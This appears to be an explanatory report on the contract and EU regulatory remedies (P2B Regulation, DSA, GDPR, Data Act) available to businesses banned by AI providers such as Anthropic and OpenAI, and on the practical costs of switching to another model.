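An American customer of Anthropic or OpenAI would normally bring a breach of contract claim under California law. The customer's main difficulty is getting evidence, because the provider holds the records of what triggered the ban. Arbitration can help because the arbitrator can order the provider to produce relevant documents. The customer might then learn why it was banned, even if it recovers little money.

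California law also imposes a duty of good faith in every contract. A provider that has discretion must use it honestly, though the duty can't override a right that the contract plainly grants. The duty would help a customer most if they could show that a security concern was a pretext for removing a competitor. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury, but can still cap them for a pure breach of contract, which is what most mistaken bans would be.

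Delay is a bigger problem than the legal standard. Anthropic's contract requires 45 days of informal negotiation before arbitration, and OpenAI's requires 60. At $20,000 a week, the translation company would lose almost $129,000 in 45 days. Anthropic's terms let either side ask for equitable relief, such as a court order restoring access, and a judge acted within days in the Epic Games case. But the legal fees for such a request would probably exceed the price of the company's subscription for the year.

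Small claims court is cheaper, and OpenAI's contract allows it. In California, companies can claim up to $6,250 there, generally without a lawyer, so the court could award the translation company the full amount it can recover under OpenAI's cap. Anthropic's commercial terms have no such exception.

A provider might also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many lawsuits over what their users post and how the services moderate it. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court relied on Section 230 to dismiss claims by a journalist Twitter had suspended, including one for breach of contract. But in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court let contract claims proceed because they rested on the company's own promises. An AI provider's defense looks weaker than Twitter's, because a private conversation with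 a model isn't a publication in the ordinary sense and the model writes part of it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has often treated small businesses as consumers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. A provider would answer that customers could have kept copies of their work, and that fast suspensions protect everyone else. Deception may be easier to prove. If OpenAI promised that its team would review appeals but software alone rejected them, the promise would be misleading. A business can complain to the FTC but can't sue under the FTC Act.

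### Britain's reasonableness test, and how Irish law may avoid it

British law is stricter about standard terms between businesses. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company can't use its own written standard terms to exclude liability for a breach unless the exclusion is reasonable. The same test applies if it claims a right to provide "no performance at all", which describes a suspension. The company has to prove that its clause is reasonable. Courts consider the two sides' bargaining power, whether the customer could have bought elsewhere on better terms and, for a cap on liability, the company's resources and insurance.

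The results depend heavily on who the customer is. In *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), a computer company's faulty software cost a local council far more than the contract's £100,000 liability cap. The company couldn't rely on the cap, partly because it had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits because experienced businesses had negotiated the deal on roughly equal terms. The translation company's position looks more like the council's, since it negotiated none of its terms.

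But a British customer may never get to make that argument, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements put British customers under Irish law, which has no equally broad test for contracts between businesses. Anthropic also sends their disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. The British Act can override a choice of foreign law made mainly to evade it, but both companies could reply that they chose Irish law because they run their European business from Ireland. European rules on notice and reasons are a separate matter.

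A British letting agency might do better against the maker of its property-management program. If that contract is under English law, the maker's standard terms have to pass the test even though the AI provider's terms don't.

### Why providers limit their liability, and what bigger customers get

The cap's most obvious purpose is to protect a provider from many claims at once. Suppose a provider has 500,000 business customers that each pay $500 a month, or $3 billion a year in total. If a fault locked all of them out for a week and each lost $20,000, full compensation would cost $10 billion. No provider could take on that risk at the service's present price. The cap also protects customers, since Anthropic's applies to most claims the company might bring against them.

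This argument is much weaker for mistaken bans, which usually happen one at a time. If the same provider wrongly banned 500 of those businesses in a year and each lost $20,000, compensation would cost $10 million, or $20 for each of its 500,000 customers. Checking claims, some of them fraudulent, would add to the cost. Still, a provider could afford a modest guarantee, perhaps limited to established businesses whose bans it later reverses.

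Some customers already get better terms. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, approved on 30 April 2026, drops ordinary rule violations as grounds for suspension, leaving only legal requirements and security emergencies. A suspension may last only as long as reasonably necessary, and OpenAI must keep providing the service while an alleged breach is in dispute. If OpenAI discontinues a service, it refunds the unused part of the fee. The agreement keeps OpenAI's liability cap of 12 months' payments, with exceptions for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence.

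Private companies can negotiate through an order form, the document that sets out what they are buying. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a signed order form overrides the standard terms, and most later changes to those terms don't affect it. A large company can use the form to add a named contact or a notice period. A small firm that buys through OpenAI's website accepts an automated order page instead, and later changes to the terms apply to it.

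## European rights to notice, reasons and appeal

Anthropic and OpenAI use Irish law for their contracts with European business customers, but a contract can't override EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state. Three of these regulations can entitle a customer to notice, reasons or an appeal. The Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation of 2019 protects firms that sell through online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) protects people and companies when an online service restricts their content or closes their accounts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the decisions that software may make about individuals. The EU adopted all three before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so how they apply to an AI provider is often unclear.

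### What the 2019 Regulation requires

The P2B Regulation protects "business users", meaning companies and self-employed people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary such as a marketplace, app store or booking site. Both the business and its consumers must be in the EU, but the platform can be based anywhere.

Article 3 requires a platform's terms to be in plain language and to list the grounds on which the platform may suspend or terminate service to a business. The platform must give at least 15 days' notice of any change to its terms, or longer if businesses need time to adapt, and a business can leave before the change takes effect. The platform can skip the notice if the law requires an immediate change, or if it faces an unforeseen and imminent danger such as fraud or malware. Terms that break these rules are void. For comparison, Anthropic gave OpenClaw's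 users less than a day's notice in April 2026.

Article 4 requires a platform that restricts or suspends particular goods or services to send the business a statement of reasons by the time the restriction starts. If the platform ends its whole service to a business, it must send the statement 30 days beforehand. The statement must give the specific facts, including anything a third party alleged, and the ground in the platform's terms.

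The platform can terminate without the 30 days' notice in three situations:

1. The law requires it to act sooner.
2. National law gives it an imperative reason to end the contract, which could cover a first but serious fraud.
3. It can show that the business repeatedly broke its terms.

Even then, the platform must send its reasons promptly, unless the law forbids that or the business is a repeat offender. Withholding reasons from repeat offenders makes sense when they are fraudsters, but a business can also build up a record through the platform's mistakes. Amazon mistakenly removed the infant-product company's listings at least six times, and a European seller with the same history might look like a repeat offender.

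Article 4 covers the suspension of individual products and the termination of the whole service, but it doesn't clearly cover an open-ended suspension of a whole account. A court might treat such a suspension as a termination, but the business would have to go to court to find out.

Under Article 11, platforms must handle complaints from business users free of charge and within a reasonable time, and explain the result to each business individually. A platform that reverses a lockout must quickly restore the business's access, including access to its data. Platforms must also publish yearly complaint figures, which is why Apple publishes a separate report on complaints from developers. Article 12 requires platforms to name at least two mediators and pay a reasonable share of the cost of mediation, though neither side has to accept a settlement. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more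 than €10 million in turnover are exempt from both articles.

Article 15 leaves enforcement and penalties to each member state, so a seller's protection depends partly on how active its national regulator is.

### Orders against Booking.com and Refurbed

Regulators rarely used the P2B Regulation in its first five years. *P2B Regulation has teeth*, an article by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes two recent exceptions. In one, France's consumer protection and competition authority ordered Booking.com in July 2025 to bring its terms into line with the Regulation by 31 January 2026. The authority found that the terms fell short on giving reasons for suspensions and terminations, among other faults. Daily penalties for missing the deadline could have reached a total of €69.35 million. Booking.com made 44 changes, which took effect two days before the deadline.

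In November 2025, Italy's communications authority warned Refurbed, a much smaller Austrian marketplace, for explaining its search rankings too late. It went further over Refurbed's complaints system, issuing a formal order because sellers had no clear instructions for complaining and Refurbed had not published the required yearly figures. Refurbed had 30 days to submit a plan and another 120 days to carry it out.

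These orders improved the rules for thousands of businesses, but neither was about restoring a particular seller's account. A hotel that Booking.com wrongly removed would still have to use the complaints system, mediation or the courts. The French case suggests that a large enough penalty can quickly change a standard contract that no small customer could negotiate.

### Three firms and the definition of a platform

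These protections help an AI provider's customer only if the provider's service counts as an "online intermediation service". Such a service must let businesses offer goods or services to consumers, with the aim of starting direct transactions between them, and must be provided under a contract with those businesses.

Suppose the letting agency, with its team plan and its tenants' chatbot, is in Dublin. It finds landlords and tenants through its own website, not through the AI provider. The provider therefore isn't an intermediary, and the agency has no rights against it under the P2B Regulation, even if a lockout would seriously damage its business.

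A studio in Lisbon sells consumers a language-learning app that runs on an AI provider's API. The provider doesn't connect the studio with its customers, so the Regulation doesn't protect the studio's access to the API either. Apple's App Store does connect them, so Apple would normally owe the studio 30 days' notice before closing its developer account. The AI provider could make the same app useless by cutting off the API, without owing the studio any notice under the Regulation.

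A cooking school in Bologna has an app in a chatbot's app directory, such as ChatGPT's, that offers times and takes bookings when someone asks the chatbot for a weekend pasta class. The directory probably counts as an online intermediation service because it works much like an app store and the school has accepted the provider's terms for developers. It doesn't matter if customers pay on the school's own website. If the school taught only chefs sent by restaurants, it would lose the protection that comes with this classification, because none of its customers would be consumers.

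The cooking school's rights would cover its place in the directory but not everything else it buys from the provider. If its app also used the provider's API to write recipes, the provider might have to give 30 days' notice before removing the app from the directory but might not have to give any before switching off the API account.

The legal scholar Jan-Frederick Göhsl reads the definition more narrowly, arguing that the platform must have a contract with the consumer as well as the business. The Commission's 2018 draft required both, but the final text mentions only the contract with the business. His reading would make little difference to the cooking school, since people who use a chatbot through an account already have a contract with its provider.

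Göhsl's example of an AI shopping agent falls outside the definition on either reading. The agent can visit a shop's website and buy something for its user even though the agent's provider has no contract with the shop. If the agent stopped visiting, the shop would have no right to an explanation under Article 4.

### When the Digital Services Act covers an AI service

The DSA covers companies as well as individuals, whether or not they sell to consumers. It could help the letting agency, depending on which part of the provider's service the agency uses.

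A hosting service stores information from its users at their request. It must send a statement of reasons under Article 17 when it restricts content or closes an account because of what the user provided. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public. It must also let users complain under Article 20 and take disputes to an outside body under Article 21. These three articles don't apply to search engines as such.

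| AI service | Likely status under the DSA | Reasons (Article 17) | Complaint and outside settlement (Articles 20 and 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access with little or no storage | Probably not hosting | Probably no | No |
| Cloud account that also hosts the firm's website and data | Hosting | Yes | No |
| Chat assistant that saves private conversations and files | Arguably hosting | Arguably | No |
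| Public directory of other companies' apps or chatbots | Online platform | Yes | Yes |
| Web search inside an assistant | Search engine | Not by itself | Not by itself |

The third row matters most to small firms and is the most uncertain. An agency that uploads templates to a shared project is asking the provider to store them, much as it would with an online drive. But the provider can argue that its main service is generating text and that the saved files only support that service. No EU court seems to have settled the question.

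The law is clearer for cloud services, because the DSA gives cloud computing as an example of hosting. If the small organisation that lost its Google cloud account after testing OpenClaw had been in the EU, it would have had a good argument that Google owed it a statement of reasons.

Anthropic takes a narrow view of its duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA). In its February 2026 overview, which covers only its chat service, Claude.ai, it accepts that "some aspects" of the service fall within the DSA. The overview doesn't list them, but it mentions blocking web addresses in search results and taking action against accounts. If search is the main feature covered, a firm banned over a private conversation may have no right to a statement of reasons. An Irish subsidiary provides Claude.ai in the EU, so Ireland's regulator would be the first to decide whether Anthropic is right.

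ChatGPT has been designated a very large online search engine, so OpenAI will have to assess the risks the service poses to society and pay for independent audits, among other duties. The designation doesn't by itself give users the rights in Articles 17, 20 and 21. To claim those rights, a banned customer would have to show that ChatGPT is also a hosting service or an online platform, which is plausible because it stores users' files and lets them publish custom chatbots. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 also described human review of appeals against account closures, which suggests that OpenAI accepted at least some of the duties in those articles.

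### What a banned customer could demand

Where Article 17 applies, the statement of reasons must reach the customer no later than the day the restriction starts. It must set out:

- what the provider has restricted and for how long
- the facts behind the decision
- whether software detected the problem or made the decision
- the law or term that the customer allegedly broke, and why the content breaks it
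- how to challenge the decision

Anthropic's email to Belo would have failed this test because it included neither the facts nor the rule. Belo couldn't have relied on the DSA for its staff in Argentina, but a Spanish company that received the same email might be able to.

Article 17 has no general exception for security. However, a service need not give reasons to senders of deceptive bulk advertising, and the reasons it gives others need only be as specific as is "reasonably possible" in the circumstances. A provider could probably name the type of misuse and the date without revealing the exact signal that triggered its detector.

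The biggest limitation is that Article 17 of the DSA covers only decisions based on information the user provided. A ban over a prompt asking for malware would count if the service is a hosting service, but a ban over a login from an unsupported country, a disputed card payment or a Chinese parent company probably wouldn't. Many of the bans that honest businesses find most confusing may therefore fall outside the DSA. Article 4 of the P2B Regulation applies whatever the platform's reason, but few AI customers can use it.

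Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives customers of online platforms at least six months to complain. The platform must handle complaints for free and can't leave the decision to software alone. If Article 20 covers ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI would find it hard to defend rejecting complaints within seconds.

Next the customer can take the dispute to any settlement body certified by an EU member state, at little or no cost. If the customer wins, the platform must pay the fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide, which is far too long for the translation company that loses $20,000 a week. The body's decisions also aren't binding, which is why Google could decline to implement the rulings against Google Play.

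Customers can enforce these rights in court. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a researcher whose X account had become hard to find in searches, partly because X had not given him the reasons that Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires. Article 54 also lets customers claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA. A firm whose ban was justified would have lost its account even with better reasons, so a claimant would have to show that the missing explanation caused its loss. It could argue, for example, that it would have corrected a misunderstanding in a day if it had known what the provider suspected.

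### Why data protection law seldom helps a company

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed. But the person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result, which is close to what a banned AI customer needs.

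The rights under Article 22 belong only to human beings, so a limited company can't rely on them. A self-employed translator with an account in her own name can, and so can an employee who pays for an individual plan. The letting agency would therefore have weaker rights after it moved its staff to a team plan than its employee had with her own subscription.

The other obstacle is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Anthropic told Belo that its team had reviewed the evidence, and genuine human review would take a ban outside the article. But courts have examined whether such reviews are genuine. Uber said its staff had been involved in closing the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, but in 2023 Amsterdam's Court of Appeal found that their role was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can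 itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a provider whose reviewers almost always accept a classifier's finding might still be making automated decisions.

An individual can also use Article 15 to request a copy of their personal data, which the company must normally provide within a month. For automated decisions, the company must also give a meaningful explanation of how the software reached its result. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that a company can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret, because a regulator or court must weigh the secret against the person's right to know. The customer who got only 235 bytes from Anthropic's export tool could have requested the missing conversations this way if the GDPR covered them.

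The right is less useful on a team plan, where the employer usually decides how the data is used and the provider only processes it on the employer's behalf. The provider could therefore tell a locked-out employee to ask her employer, even though the employer has lost access too. The EU Data Act has separate rules on moving a company's data to another provider.

### The plan to repeal the 2019 Regulation

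On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. It argued that the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, had made much of the Regulation unnecessary. According to BDK Advokati, it also pointed out that businesses had made surprisingly few formal complaints. Under the proposal, Articles 4, 11 and 15 would have stayed in force until 31 December 2032, along with three definitions.

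That would have kept the rights to reasons and 30 days' notice for several years, but weakened them. Article 4 requires a platform to cite one of the grounds listed in its terms, but the duty to list those grounds is in Article 3, which the Commission wanted to repeal. The DSA has a similar duty for restrictions on users' content, but it doesn't cover a dispute over fees, for example.

Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands objected to the repeal in a joint position paper, *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*. They accepted that some articles overlap with newer laws, but argued that the DSA doesn't replace the regulation's notice periods for changed terms and terminations. The DSA's complaints system covers only illegal content and alleged violations of a platform's terms, while Article 11 of the P2B Regulation also covers technical faults and other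 problems. The four governments wanted these protections to be permanent.

They also disputed the idea that businesses don't use the Regulation, reporting a growing number of complaints. Both sides may be right if complaints are increasing but still few. Fear may also stop some businesses from complaining. The French hoteliers described their relationship with the booking sites as "forced coexistence", and a hotel that depends on one site for its guests has good reason not to report that site.

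The four governments' last argument was about who enforces the law. Under the DSA, the country where a service has its European base usually has the main responsibility, which for Anthropic and OpenAI is Ireland. The P2B Regulation lets a country protect its own businesses, as France did. But in 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not use the Regulation to justify requiring platforms based in other member states to register and submit financial information.

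### What the Council would keep

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, moved towards the four governments' view. By 21 May 2026, its draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), amended the Regulation instead of repealing it. Its June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), listed the same deletions, except that it also kept a paragraph on regular reviews.

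| Article | What it gives a business user | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Clear terms and 15 days' notice of changes | Repeal | Keep |
| 4 | Reasons, and 30 days' notice of termination | Keep until the end of 2032 | Keep |
| 5 and 7 | Information on rankings and on how a platform favours its own products | Repeal | Keep |
| 8 | No retroactive changes to terms, and information on access to data after the contract ends | Repeal | Delete |
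| 9 and 10 | Information on access to data, and on limits to selling more cheaply elsewhere | Repeal | Delete |
| 11 | Free internal complaints | Keep until the end of 2032 | Keep |
| 12 and 13 | Mediation | Repeal | Delete |
| 14 | Lawsuits by trade associations | Repeal | Delete |
| 15 | National enforcement | Keep until the end of 2032 | Keep |

The Council of the EU apparently intended to keep these articles permanently. Its accompanying note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), says the Council retained Article 18(1) so that the remaining articles would be reviewed every three years, which would make little sense if most of them were due to expire.

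A suspended seller would still lose some protections. Article 8 requires platforms to explain what happens to a business's data after the contract ends, and the DSA has no equivalent. Mediation under Article 12 can cover withheld payments, whereas Article 21 of the DSA covers only disputes about content and the accounts restricted because of it. Article 14 lets a trade association sue on behalf of businesses that can't afford to sue or that fear retaliation. Without Article 14, small firms would depend more on their national regulator.

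The Council's approach would also avoid a problem that Göhsl identified. The Digital Markets Act borrows its definitions of intermediation services and search engines from the P2B Regulation, so a complete repeal would leave those terms undefined. The Council's draft keeps both definitions and deletes only those of mediation and of ancillary goods and services. Göhsl saw the planned repeal as a chance to update the borrowed definitions for AI agents and chatbots. Under the Council's draft, legislators would not need to update them, and the Dublin agency and the Lisbon studio would remain unprotected.

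The Council withdrew the June draft from a meeting of member states' ambassadors before it reached a vote because it lacked enough support, according to Tar's *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* (2026). Another attempt failed on 7 October. The ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, as Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports. Rijo describes changes to trade secrets and privacy rules between the drafts but none to the P2B articles, so the October position probably keeps Articles 3, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 15, though the June draft does not prove this.

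The European Parliament had not adopted a position on the package by late October, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments. In June, a joint draft report by two of its committees largely preserved an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament's position on the P2B Regulation is harder to predict. Negotiations with the Council can start only once Parliament has agreed on its text, as White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains. Until the two agree on a final law and it takes effect, the whole P2B Regulation remains in force.

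## Moving a business to another model

A firm locked out of its AI account can rarely use European rules to get it back within days, so it usually has to switch to another provider's model. A firm that uses AI only to draft letters can switch almost at once, but one whose own product runs on the model may need weeks, depending on how much of its earlier work it can reuse.

### What moves and what stays behind

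| What the firm has built | How well it moves | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, templates and its own code | Easily | Keep copies outside the AI account |
| Standard connections to email, calendars and files | Easily | Log in again and reset the access rules |
| Prompts and standing instructions | With rework | Copy the text, then test it on the new model |
| Test questions | With rework | Keep the questions, but check that the marking doesn't depend on the old model's style |
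| Agent settings | With rework | Rebuild permissions, limits and tool descriptions in the new product |
| Conversation histories | Partly | Export them as a file, which the new assistant may be able to read but not continue |
| Stored memory | Partly, or not at all | Ask the old assistant to write it out |
| Fine-tuned models | Not at all | Train a replacement |

A fine-tuned model is a provider's model with extra training on a business's examples. The business can normally use it only through that provider, so if it loses its account, it also loses the model. If it has kept the examples, it can train another model on them, but it has to pay for the training and testing again.

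Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists histories, tool permissions and tests tuned to one model among the switching costs that protect American AI companies from cheaper rivals. Switching is easiest for a firm that plans its move while it can still log in. After a ban, an export may contain almost nothing; one customer received a 235-byte file.

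### Compatible APIs, connectors and routers

Many AI companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its API. A developer can switch between them by changing the web address, the API key and the model's name, and leave most of the code alone. This works best for plain questions and answers. Features such as file storage, web search and caching differ more between providers, so a program that relies on them takes more work to move.

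The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, does a similar job for tools. It is a shared standard for connecting AI models to outside programs and data. If the letting agency's freelancer builds an MCP connector to the tenant database, the agency can use it with any assistant that supports the protocol, including OpenAI's. But after a switch, someone still has to enter the passwords and decide again what the assistant may read or change.

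A routing service gives a firm access to many companies' models through one account. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace, a buyer can switch models by changing a single string of text (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*). A developer can also name a fallback model for OpenRouter to use under specified conditions (Fradkin, 2025, *Demand for LLMs*). Switching models this way is very fast, but the router can suspend accounts too. A firm that uses a router to reach a provider that has banned it might also be breaking that provider's rules.

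Some assistants, including Claude, can import memory from a rival. The user asks the old assistant to write out everything it has stored about them and their work, then pastes the text into the new one. This carries over facts and preferences, such as the agency's rule never to promise a repair date, but not the conversations behind them. The export requires a working account with the old provider, so a firm has to do it before being banned.

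### How well prompts survive a move

In three recent experiments, researchers took prompts that software had tuned for one model and used them with another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers improved the new model's accuracy on chess puzzles, 16 reduced it and two made no difference. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) found that a prompt tuned for the model itself raised scores on software tasks by 3.5 points on average, while one tuned for a different model raised them by 1.3 points. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), transferred prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average in a test of logical inference. A transferred prompt therefore rarely ruins the new model's answers, but it can lose much of the tuning's benefit.

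A commercial case was more encouraging. Verint, a company that makes customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million questions a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how Verint's team tested the candidates:

1. They excluded models that failed Verint's checks on privacy, licensing, bias, cost and regional availability.
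2. They dropped models that could not reliably produce the XML format Verint's software expects.
3. They compared the remaining models' answers with the old model's, using people's judgements to correct for errors in the automatic marking.
4. They dropped models that were slower, gave up on more questions or did not clearly match the old model's accuracy.
5. They checked the style of the answers, then chose models that together covered every region.

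Both of OpenAI's open-weight models failed at the second step. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the same trouble with the format until the team added a few examples to the prompt, and it became the main replacement. The team then tried to adapt the prompt written for Claude to another of the chosen models, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automatic tools. None of the new versions was clearly better than the original.

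Verint had its own test questions, people to mark answers and a working system to compare against. A small firm without these might not notice that the new model sometimes leaves out a bracket the firm's software needs.

Even an upgrade from the same provider can cause this kind of fault. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. When a test's average score rose, up to 8.3% of its questions still got reliably worse answers. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small format differences. A person would hardly have noticed the difference, but a program that needs the exact format could have failed.

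The letting agency would probably find 30 real questions from tenants, with agreed good answers, more useful than a published benchmark. The owner could put the questions to a new model in an afternoon and see which answers were worse.

### When a provider retires a model

Model retirements show how businesses and developers handle a forced move they know about in advance. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

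Most developers in the largest study of model retirements still switched models late. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, for changes that moved an application off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the model had shut down, and the median change came 39 days after the shutdown. Some failures went unnoticed because the software hid them, as in an application for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

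The 82% figure overstates how many working products broke. Of the late changes that Kim's coders confirmed, only 40% were repairs to live software, while 45% looked like planned changes with no sign of a failure. Many public projects are probably hobbies or abandoned experiments. But the study also misses projects that nobody ever repaired.

Longer notice seems to help developers move on time. Developers were late in 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, but in only 13% of moves away from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year. But 97% of moves away from an OpenAI preview model were late, even with six months' notice. Leaving the Assistants API also required a rewrite, which may have made people plan earlier. Some developers may never have seen the warning, because providers email it to whoever created the API key. If the letting agency's freelancer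 created the key, he would get the email.

The size of the change depended mostly on what the developer had built:

| Type of application | Typical files changed | Typical lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 5 | 63 |
| Search through the firm's own documents | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Changing six lines takes little work, but most of these developers stayed with the same provider and moved to the model it recommended. Of those who named the new model, only 8% changed provider, and another 16% added a second one. A banned firm can't just change the model name in its code, because it has lost access to the successor as well. The line counts also exclude time spent testing.

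Kim also found that applications with software for switching between models needed smaller repairs than other complex applications, but the repairs were about as likely to be late. Being able to switch doesn't help much if nobody has tried the second model or noticed that the first has stopped working.

### Who switches, and who stays

Spending shifts quickly between models on the OpenRouter marketplace. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that other companies' newer models take about four-fifths of the lost share. Taboga estimates that the closed models of four American companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July, although their total use nearly tripled as the market grew quickly.

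Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as application developers who want the option to switch models, and expect large companies with carefully tested systems to switch more slowly. Even OpenRouter's customers can stick with what they already use. Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, drew users mainly from the previous Claude model. *State of AI* (2026) found that a model priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That compares different models at their existing prices, so it doesn't show how customers would react if one provider raised its price.

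In a survey reported by *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two AI assistants, but they were a technically minded group. Hale reports an average of 1.6 AI tools per small business, which suggests that most small firms are less well prepared to switch. Even a firm that has used a second assistant may still have a lot of work to do to set up its templates and instructions there.

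*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why firms stay with a provider. A firm that works with one family of models learns where they fail and how to phrase requests, which makes the next version cheaper to adopt. If that knowledge doesn't apply to a rival's models, the firm has a reason to stay even without a contract or technical barrier. The paper calls this learning-based lock-in. For example, if adapting to its provider's next model would cost the agency $1,000 and adapting to a rival's would cost $3,000, the rival's model would have to be worth $2,000 more for the agency to switch.

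Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how an AI developer sets its price and its openness, meaning how much information and how many tools it shares. When customers learn little, the developer shares everything and charges a high fee before they leave. When they learn more, it keeps the fee high but shares less to make a rival's model harder to adopt. When learning is very strong, it charges a low fee at first because customers who gain experience will probably stay. In that case, a law forcing the developer to share everything could backfire by removing its reason to charge a low fee. This risk can disappear if customers can take their experience with them.

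This is theory, and nobody seems to have measured how much of a small firm's experience with one model carries over to another. But it suggests that a cheap first year is a poor guide to the cost of depending on a provider. Written notes and test questions may help, because they turn one employee's intuition about a model into something the firm can use with a different model.

Large companies can leave gradually. Microsoft and Meta, two of Anthropic's biggest customers, are trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*. Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* reports that Microsoft has cut its planned spending of $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology by a third, and that the number of Meta employees using Claude Code has fallen from about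 60,000 to 30,000. Microsoft's main reason was cost, according to 鲍's *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖*. Layoffs explain part of the fall at Meta.

Both companies make their own replacements and chose when to start switching. Even so, Meta spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in a recent 28-day period, or about $3,500 per remaining user. A small firm can't build its own model, but it has fewer people to retrain and may be able to move everything in a week. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and saved several million dollars, according to Taboga.

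### What the EU Data Act gives a customer who wants to leave

The EU's Data Act, whose main rules have applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of "data processing services" a right to switch providers. Under Article 25, the contract must let a customer start the process at any time:

1. The customer gives notice, which the provider may not set at more than two months.
2. A transition of up to 30 days follows. The provider must help with the move and keep the service running, and the contract stays in force (CMS's *Data Act and Cloud Service Providers (Part 2)* explains the sequence). In exceptional cases the transition can last up to seven months, according to Deloitte Legal.
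3. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

Providers may currently charge customers no more for switching than it costs the provider. From 12 January 2027 they will not be allowed to charge for switching at all, according to the European Parliament's summary. The ban will help firms that have to move huge amounts of data out of a cloud account, but it would do little for the letting agency, whose $6,000 switching cost consists of staff time and a freelancer's fees. Providers can still impose proportionate penalties for ending a contract early, according to Deloitte Legal.

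Whether these rules cover an AI provider's API is not settled. The definition of a covered service follows the usual definition of cloud computing: on-demand network access to a shared pool of configurable, scalable computing resources. DLA Piper (2025) concludes that most providers of online software, platforms and infrastructure must comply. The European Commission's non-binding guidance, *FAQ Data Act* (2026), also includes all three types, but its answers on scope don't mention AI APIs.

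A customer could argue that an API fits the definition because it provides computing on demand and scales with use. The provider could reply that it sells a model's answers and that the customer doesn't configure any computing resources. The customer's argument looks stronger, especially if the customer gets the model through a cloud platform that also stores the customer's data. A team plan with shared projects and saved files may well be covered too, because it resembles ordinary online software.

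If the Act applies, the customer could export its inputs and the resulting outputs, according to the Commission's guidance. This should cover prompts and conversations. The customer could also move "digital assets" that it has the right to use, such as settings and access rules. The provider can keep data that contains its own trade secrets or intellectual property, so the customer probably couldn't take a fine-tuned model.

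The proposed Digital Omnibus would exempt some small businesses from parts of these rules, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The exemption applies to small providers, for contracts they signed by 12 September 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are too large to qualify. The small company that makes the letting agency's property-management program might qualify, and the agency could then find it harder to get its records out.

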